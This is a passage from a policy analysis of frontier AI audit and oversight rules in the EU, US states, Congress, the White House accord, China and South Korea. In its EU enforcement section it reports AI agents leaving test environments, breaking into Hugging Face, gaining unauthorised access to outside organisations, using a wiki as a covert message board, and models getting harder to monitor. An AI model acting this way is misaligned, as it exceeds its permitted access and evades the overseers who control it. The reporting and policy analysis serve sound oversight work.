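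A signatory may skip the outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The signatory must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm, and know of no other difference that could materially raise the risk. The signatory must know the reference model well. That model must either predate the Code or have gone through the full risk assessment, in which case the AI Office must have received its Model Report but need not have approved it.

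This exemption suits a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. It should rarely help a company releasing its most capable model yet. However, later models can rely on the same reference, so a mistake in the original assessment could carry over to them.

The other exemption applies if the company looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. It must start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It has to justify using either exemption in the Model Report. The company decides whether a candidate is qualified, so a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny might set strict criteria. But a company may also have real trouble finding evaluators. Christoph describes the pool of independent evaluators who can assess frontier models as thin.

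The AI Office is trying to make that judgement less subjective. At a workshop in July 2026, it presented evaluation experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring outside evaluators on qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which reports on the workshop, describes outside evaluators as a key element of risk assessment under Article 55(1)(b). That paragraph requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not mention outside evaluators. The AI Office thus appears to expect external evaluation as part of a proper risk assessment, though no court has tested that reading. This expectation could matter to a company such as Meta that has not signed the Code.

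A deeper form of access, called embedded evaluation, is under discussion. Outside evaluators work with a developer over an extended period and have employee-like access to its internal models, systems, staff and documents. The AI Office will hold a workshop on the method in January 2027. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the open questions include how long evaluators should stay, what access they should have, and on what grounds a company might redact or delay their findings.

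### The Commission's powers and their first use

For the first year, the AI Office could talk to providers of general-purpose models but could not compel them. Since 2 August 2026 it has had four formal powers:

- Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information.
- Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can do this when the information it has is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts.
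- Under Article 93 it can require a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk and, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding.
- Under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Companies can be fined for breaching the duties, but also for giving a misleading answer or refusing access, as the law firm WSGR warns its clients. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is therefore €15 million for a company with €200 million in turnover and, by Christoph's reckoning, more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent.

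The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical compliance dialogues as "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Limited staff may be another reason for restraint. The evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The campaign group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

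The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators and what they do with outside security recommendations. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

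Not every leading developer received the first security questions, because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some. The questions went out a few weeks after a series of incidents in which AI agents left their test environments. An OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests about the incidents, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the demand on 9 October.

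The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* later confirmed the requests. The companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed as a result. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

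Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers say the Act therefore does not cover the incidents. But Article 55 expressly includes risks from a model's development, and signatories of the Code promise to manage risk before and after release. The exclusion also does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, though that phrase seems to describe planned trials more than escapes. The lawyers' argument looks weakest where the agent was running on a model already on sale. The dispute will matter most if the Commission moves from asking questions to issuing orders or fines.

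Incident reporting has been hard to judge from outside. Under the Code, a signatory must send an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported a separate incident, in which its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board, but a spokesman would not say when the report arrived. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the date matters because OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly.

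According to the same article, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both. It is unclear whether this testing was connected to Article 92. The next day the spokesman said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". But every formal use of the powers that the Commission or the press had reported by early December 2026 was a request for information.

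### Does the EU require audits?

The EU will require audits of some high-risk AI systems from December 2027, but the wording of the AI Act does not require them for the most capable general-purpose models.

| What needs checking | Who checks | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Most Annex III systems, such as hiring tools | The provider | Compulsory self-assessment from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk biometric systems | A notified body or public authority, unless the provider fully applies the standards or substitute specifications | Compulsory from 2 December 2027 |
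| AI in products such as medical devices | Usually the product's notified body | Compulsory from 2 August 2028 |
| Models with systemic risk, under Article 55 | The provider, with outside help if it chooses | Compulsory testing since 2 August 2025, but no compulsory outsider |
| The same models, under the Code | Independent evaluators, with two exemptions | Voluntary, through signing |
| Security of those models, under the Code | Independent reviewers, if internal expertise is inadequate | Voluntary, through signing |
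| Any general-purpose model, under Article 92 | The AI Office or experts it appoints | At the AI Office's initiative since 2 August 2026 |

The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo yearly outside audits. This duty applies because of their size, regardless of any models they use.

The Code is voluntary, but signatories are under pressure to follow it, because a company that signs and then ignores it would have to persuade the AI Office that it complies with the law some other way. In an external evaluation under the Code, the company sets the criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether the results meet them, so the evaluation is not necessarily an audit. An Article 92 evaluation is closer to an audit because the AI Office can judge the results against the law, but the AI Office decides whether to begin one.

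In November 2026 three campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to close this gap. In their open letter, which Uuk summarises, they object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They call for the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including how much computing power a company used and what its evaluations found.

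## American frontier AI laws, bills and voluntary commitments

The United States has no federal statute on the safety of the most capable models. Three states have passed their own laws. One of them, Illinois, will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. A bill in Congress would go further and have licensed outsiders judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough. The Trump administration has instead collected voluntary promises from six companies.

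### Three state laws, one with an audit

California passed the first of these laws, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and amendments in 2026 brought it closer to California's law. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from the audit provision in the Illinois law.

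Each law covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a frontier model, which is a general model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Those duties would not apply to the chatbot company imagined earlier, which has $200 million in revenue and keeps model weights on its engineers' laptops, or to a laboratory that has spent billions on training but has no product to sell yet.

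The Illinois penalties below come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and the Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same | The same |
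| Security of model weights | Publish a framework describing it, and follow the framework | The same | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
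| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for the framework and audit |

The frontier AI framework in the second row is a developer's published account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must describe the cybersecurity practices that stop insiders and outsiders from altering or taking unreleased model weights. None of the three laws specifies those practices, whereas the EU's Code of Practice lists measures such as encryption and regular reviews of who has access.

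The duty to report incidents is also narrow. In Illinois and California, the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a developer might never have to tell either state that a foreign spy had copied its model. Loss of control over a model also counts only if it kills or injures somebody. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts even if nobody is hurt, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 injured nobody, so a law of this kind would have required a report only if the agent deceived OpenAI in that way or the damage reached catastrophic scale.

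California and New York both considered mandatory audits. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which included a yearly audit requirement, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. A draft of the later SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, and New York's RAISE Act had an audit clause as introduced. Lawmakers dropped both clauses before the bills became law. New York legislators have since proposed bills that would restore outside verification.

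Lawyers disagree about how hard it is to comply with all three laws. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an emerging patchwork of state rules. Davis Wright Tremaine sees something close to a national standard, because developers offer the same models in every state. The second view fits these three laws better, because a developer can publish one framework for all of them and report every incident within 72 hours. The Illinois auditor would then in effect be checking the framework the company uses everywhere.

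### How the Illinois audit works

The Illinois Senate voted 52 to 5 for the bill, and the House voted 110 to 0 for it without amending it (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The audit clause is Section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The details below follow the enrolled text, the version that went to the governor.

From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10. A company that qualifies as large after that date has 90 days before the duty begins. The clause sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so a developer that hires an auditor late in 2028 might not receive a report until 2029.

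The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. The state doesn't license auditors or approve the developer's choice. The audit must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". These are extensive for financial accounts but hardly exist yet for frontier AI, so the first auditors will have to decide how much testing is enough.

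Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but they don't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor the following year. The clause also doesn't expressly bar an auditor from reviewing controls it helped design. Evidence from older audit mandates, discussed later, suggests that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor.

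The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted copies of everything the developer has published under the Act. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The clause doesn't mention staff interviews or access to computer systems or the model itself. An auditor could argue that some of these are reasonably necessary, but a developer could reply that "materials" means documents, which would leave the auditor with only what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access.

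The auditor's report must contain:

- a statement of whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for ensuring compliance;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the developer has appointed senior people to carry out its policies and given them real authority;
- the names of the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they have, and how the auditor manages such conflicts;
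- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redactions protect. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

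State officials see little more of the audit report than the public does. The developer sends the redacted report to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and to the state's attorney general. If either asks for access to the report, they again receive it with redactions under the Act. A separate clause exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so the legislature evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through a lawsuit or voluntary disclosure. But Section 10 includes no procedure for officials to challenge a redaction. Developers can redact material on cybersecurity grounds, so officials may well be unable to read the pages on how well a developer protects its model weights.

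### Passing with a weak framework

The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer complies with Section 10, which mostly requires the developer to describe its own approach in a framework and then follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it responds to incidents and how it secures its weights, but the Act sets no minimum standard for any of them.

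Suppose a developer's framework allows only staff with a business need to copy model weights, and requires a manager to review the list of those staff once a year. Four hundred engineers have a business need, so all of them may copy the weights. The manager reviews the list every January, and the auditor reports that the company has substantially complied.

A second developer's framework bars anyone from copying weights from its servers without the approval of two senior people, and requires the security team to review all approvals weekly. The team misses nine weekly reviews while moving to a new data centre. If the auditor considers this material, the report must describe it as a deviation, and the attorney general could seek a penalty because the company failed to follow its own framework. The first company received the better report, even though its weights would still be much easier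 to steal.

The Act therefore gives developers a reason to promise less, though other provisions discourage this. Frameworks are public, so researchers and competitors can criticise weak ones. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. It must also explain how it draws on national and international standards, and it may not make materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. The auditor's assessment of internal controls might also expose weak arrangements. However, the Act asks for recommendations on how the developer can comply better, so an auditor who thought the framework itself was too weak would have to go beyond that request to say so.

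The Act also doesn't require the auditor to check whether the developer reported incidents to the state on time, because that duty is in Section 15, outside the part of the Act that the audit covers. The auditor would examine the developer's written process for handling incidents. Employees are more likely to reveal a late or missing report. The Illinois General Assembly protected staff who work on critical safety incidents from retaliation if they report a violation, and large developers must let them raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

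Even with these limits, the audit can answer questions that outsiders can now only guess at. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, it was hard to tell whether the company had broken a commitment. Illinois requires large frontier developers to publish a report with every new frontier model, summarizing their catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. An auditor with access to the company's records could check whether a model counted as a frontier model and whether the published summary matched the results.

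The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of revenue for any developer large enough to need an audit. The same maximum applies to a developer that hires no auditor at all. These companies may worry more about bad publicity, or doubts among customers and investors, than about the fine.

### The FRONTIER Act: judging whether the precautions are adequate

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, want a federal system that would check the framework itself. They first proposed one in June 2026, in a discussion draft called *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, describes it as a nearly 300-page package that would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed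 a letter opposing that provision.

The sponsors then put the parts on frontier models into a separate bill, narrowed the override, and introduced the bill on 23 July as H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It uses the same threshold for a frontier model as the state laws, 10^26 operations, but divides developers into three tiers.

| Tier | Size over the previous three years | Outside check |
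|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | None, but it must publish a report on each new model and report incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | A yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | The same audit, plus a licensed verifier's assessment of whether its precautions are adequate |

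The yearly audit closely resembles the one in Illinois, with much of the same wording. It would fix one weakness by giving the auditor a right of access to staff and systems as well as documents. The auditor would still measure the developer against its own framework, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for all frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law. How much this helped would depend on how demanding the requirements were.

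The bill's main innovation is the assessment for very large developers, each of which would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan explaining its tests and methods. It would then audit the developer that hired it, judging whether the developer's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, both for models on sale and for those used only inside the company.

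The verifier would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not hold back a bad report. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it would do about any recommendations. The verifier would then have seven days to say whether that was enough, and the Under Secretary would receive this opinion within 30 days of the original report. If the verifier later concluded that new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, it would have to report that within a week.

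Federal officials could also see more than their counterparts in Illinois. The Under Secretary and the US attorney general could read a verifier's full report and its supporting materials on request. If officials thought a developer had redacted too much from the public version, the Under Secretary would have to review the redactions.

In the earlier example, a verifier could tell the first company that four hundred people were too many to have access to its weights. But the bill's criterion for making such judgments is hard to apply. It defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probability that a model will help to kill more than fifty people, or to compare that figure with the value of, say, faster drug research, so two competent verifiers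 could reach opposite conclusions. The criterion might also allow a very useful model to carry more risk, which may be reasonable in principle but gives developers a strong incentive to exaggerate the benefits.

The bill would give verifiers reasons to be both strict and lenient. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer had failed to make. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms might take on the work, because a single claim could bankrupt them. But the threat of a lawsuit is one reason auditors are careful, and the bill would remove most of that threat. The developer would also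 choose and pay its verifier, which would give the verifier another reason to be lenient.

The federal definition of a critical safety incident is broader than the state one. It would cover any theft of a frontier model's weights and any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, mentioned a loss of control from that week in a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). An advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment, and Houchin argued that such incidents should not be kept secret.

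The bill would set penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Each day of a continuing violation would count separately, so a developer that hired an auditor a month late could owe about $30 million. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order after a new finding.

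King, who supports the bill, identifies two loopholes. The first is that a company counts as very large only if it passes both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so one that had spent $15 billion on research before selling anything would not need a verifier. King would count companies that pass either threshold. The second is that the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If better methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less computation than the threshold, the law would not cover it.

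The FRONTIER Act has made little progress. BillTrack50's *US HR9925* (2026) records that it went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by September. The Great American AI Act never got past the draft stage. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse. Unless the FRONTIER Act passes in the last weeks of the session, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A new version would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and Duball reported in September that Trump still opposed federal legislation. Even if it became law early in 2027, very large developers would probably not have to hire a verifier until the second half of 2028, because the government would first have to write the licensing rules and issue a licence, and the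 developers would then have another year.

### The White House accord

Trump's alternative is the accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed on 29 September 2026. It is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the president's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. They also promised to give oversight staff enough authority, use outside assessors, and have an independent board committee review their progress.

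The accord had no dates, but the companies agreed on some in early December, after meeting the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own model-safety team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say which technical controls it will build, and when | 31 December 2026 |
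| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The companies are thus due to hire auditors a month before they must finish the standards an auditor might apply. Those standards are internal, so auditors could measure each company against rules it wrote itself, as in Illinois. Stan points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of the five pledges mentions publishing the auditor's report, and the companies face no penalty for missing a date.

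Duball reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". It might also have slight legal force, because the FTC could bring a deception claim against a company that publicly promised an audit and never carried it out. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

The accord does have the advantage of speed, since it should put auditors into six companies three months after the signing, a year before Illinois requires any. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) is less kind, summing up its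 terms as telling the companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the accord was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

The government also reviews frontier models under a separate voluntary framework, which supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The groups did not object to the reviews, but they wanted the public to know how the government conducts them.

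### The argument over compulsory audits

People who want compulsory audits argue that a developer under commercial pressure cannot be the only judge of its own safety. At OpenAI, for example, staff raised concerns about the cybersecurity of the company's models months before the Hugging Face break-in, and the company ignored them, according to a New York Times report that Duball cites. A developer could also ignore an internal safety team of the kind the accord requires, but an auditor whose report goes to the government would be harder to ignore.

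Supporters of the FRONTIER Act also think that licensed verifiers would adapt better than a detailed statute. King traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete over how to reach them. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, likes that the bill doesn't write a single test method into law and that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work failed in practice. Whether competition would improve the work depends on what developers look for in a verifier. King expects them to avoid slow or incompetent verifiers, but they might equally avoid thorough ones, and the government would then have to rely mostly on its power to revoke licences to keep verifiers thorough.

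Some developers also want legislation, including OpenAI, which supports parts of the FRONTIER Act. A single national standard would save a large developer from following several state laws and require its competitors to spend money on the same precautions. It could also give a careful developer a credible way to show customers that it keeps its promises.

Safety advocates disagree about whether the proposals are strong enough. King quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the Great American AI Act draft "net-negative as written" but the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, also preferred the FRONTIER Act. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who told NPR that reducing the risks would take robust legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. From that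 point of view, an audit that tests a company against its own promises does little to change the pressures that lead it to take risks, and protecting the verifiers from lawsuits is a step backwards.

Opponents of compulsory audits doubt that outsiders could carry them out. Trump said after the September meeting that it was "very hard" for somebody to come in and examine such complex models. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that technological change had made an earlier set of legislative proposals obsolete. Both men have a point, since few people outside the developers have the necessary skills, and a rule about today's models may not suit next year's. But the shortage of skilled outsiders also affects the accord, which asks companies to hire such people, and the FRONTIER Act addresses the risk of outdated rules by leaving the methods to verifiers and regulations.

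Others fear regulatory capture, in which large companies shape rules to keep out smaller competitors. In October 2025, shortly after Anthropic had backed SB 53, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. An audit with fixed costs would burden a small company more than a large one. The current thresholds largely avoid this, because a start-up with under $500 million in revenue needs no audit in Illinois, and one that has spent less than $1 billion on AI would need none under the FRONTIER Act. A more likely form of capture is that verifiers come to depend on a few rich clients. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to report every year on how independent the verifiers are, apparently to guard against this.

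Cost is a weaker objection for companies this large, although nobody knows yet what a thorough audit of a frontier developer would cost. In Illinois, large developers must also pay the state's costs of administering the Act. Less visibly, audits take up the time of the engineers and security staff who answer the auditor's questions, and this time could be considerable if several governments demanded separate audits.

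The most divisive question is whether the states or the federal government should set the rules. When he signed the Illinois law, Governor JB Pritzker said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to the Daily Herald. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want one national standard instead of fifty. According to their summary, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and it targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. The summary leaves unclear how a ban on new duties would affect laws already in force, but the Illinois audit requirement, which starts in 2028, would be a likely subject of litigation.

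State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and verifiers' reports, and could sue developers for penalties. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, but they could not require better audits if the federal ones proved weak.

The Illinois law offers a compromise that lets states keep their power. It directs the state's emergency management agency to identify federal laws, regulations or guidance at least as strict as the Illinois requirements on incident reporting and outside audits. A developer may then comply with the federal rules instead, and breaking them would count as a violation in Illinois. The White House accord probably wouldn't qualify, because it doesn't require anything. The FRONTIER Act might qualify if it passed without its clause overriding state law.

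## Rules in China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

China requires developers to pass a test before they open a chatbot to the public, and its national standard sets numerical pass marks. None of the American frontier laws requires such a test. South Korea requires the developers of the largest models to manage risks and send the results to a minister. The United Kingdom has published detailed but voluntary security advice.

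### China's assessment before launch

China's Interim Measures on generative AI, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, this requirement applies to most public chatbots, and their providers must complete the filing before launch.

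The provider first assesses its service and sends a report to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China. It also submits its list of blocked keywords, its test questions, its rules for labelling data and its user agreement. Officials review these documents and test the model with their own questions. They then pass the case to the national office, which decides whether to issue a filing number. A company that builds its service on another provider's filed model normally needs only a shorter local registration.

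The provider may do the assessment with its own staff or hire an outside institution. The criteria come from the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Its intended users include third-party evaluation institutions. The provider must organise another in-house assessment after an important update to the model.

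The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended rather than compulsory. But the standard is partly meant to support filing, so a provider that ignored it would have to convince officials some other way. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft it.

### The Chinese pass marks

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
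|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Not specified | At most 5 per cent illegal or unhealthy content |
| Filtered training data, checked by people | 4,000 items each of text, images, audio and video | At least 96 per cent acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10 per cent of the data | At least 98 per cent acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90 per cent acceptable |
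| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95 per cent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5 per cent refused |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. The provider writes its own test questions and must have at least 2,000, covering every language and medium the service supports. At least 50 must address each of the 17 risks that concern political and social content or discrimination, and at least 20 must address each of the other 14. The provider must update the questions every month.

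The refusal tests use two more sets of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. The questions it should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health, so a model cannot pass by refusing every question on a sensitive subject.

Only the 5 per cent limit on data sources and the 90 per cent threshold for answers appear in the main text of the standard. The other figures are in an appendix of reference methods, so officials have more freedom to accept a different test.

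A model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, and those answers may all concern the same subject, because there is no separate pass mark for each risk. Suppose a provider has 500 questions that its model should refuse, 20 of them about terrorism, and the model answers all 20 but refuses the rest. A random sample of 300 will contain about 12 of the terrorism questions, so the model will refuse about 96 per cent of the sample and pass. The size of the sample also limits what a pass proves about questions that were not in it (see the section on testing methods).

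Casper and colleagues' warning about developers who know the test questions also applies here. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training but does not require a separate bank for the final assessment. A provider could therefore train its model to pass its own test, and the main safeguard against this is that officials use their own questions.

### How much of this is security?

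The Chinese word *ānquán* means both "safety" and "security". The drafters' English title uses "security", but the translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mostly chose "safety". They did so because the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage.

The list of 31 risks supports the translators' choice, and every pass mark in the table applies to content. The list begins with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system, then covers separatism, terrorism, pornography, discrimination, copyright infringement and invasion of privacy. The last two risks are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

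The standard includes some protection against attack. Providers must regularly audit the security of their code and development tools, inspect the model for backdoors, and monitor what users type for injection attacks, data theft and adversarial inputs. They must also separate the computers that train the model from those that serve users. The assessor checks most of these duties by reading documents. For backdoors, for example, the assessor confirms that the provider has a detection method and has kept records of using it. The assessor does not have to look for a backdoor, so a provider that kept these records would pass even if its method were poor.

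The standard does not mention model weights. The company whose engineers keep the weights on their laptops could still satisfy its rule on separate environments by training the model on one set of servers and running it for customers on another. China's general cybersecurity rules require outside testing of many important networks, and that testing might reveal the problem.

CSET's editors also doubt how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release models quickly.

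### South Korea's duties above 10^26 operations

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 sets safety duties for AI that meets three conditions, which the trade association BSA lists in its *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026). The AI must have been trained using at least 10^26 computing operations, the same figure as in the American state laws. It must also use the most advanced technology and pose a risk of widespread and significant impact on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

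The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life, from training onwards, and set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The Act leaves the details to a ministerial notice, and in August 2026 the ministry was consulting on a draft. The draft would require a company to report an incident within 24 hours of learning of it, describe its initial response within seven days of that first report, and explain the cause and its remedies within 15 days.

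BSA, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wants the ministry to wait until a working group has finished reviewing the Act. It also objects to how the draft divides the duties between companies. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 10^25 in further training, the total reaches the threshold. The second company could then take on every duty in Article 32, including assessing risks from training it did not carry out, while the first would have none. This is a real problem, but it should be rare for now because few companies can afford that much further training.

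The definition of an incident may cause more trouble. It covers any case in which an AI malfunction, or something similar, infringes a person's life, body or fundamental rights or seriously harms public safety. BSA points out that fundamental rights in South Korea's constitution include privacy, honour and property, so a company might not know whether to report a chatbot's false statement about somebody. However, the theft of a model's weights might not have to be reported until somebody used the copy to do harm.

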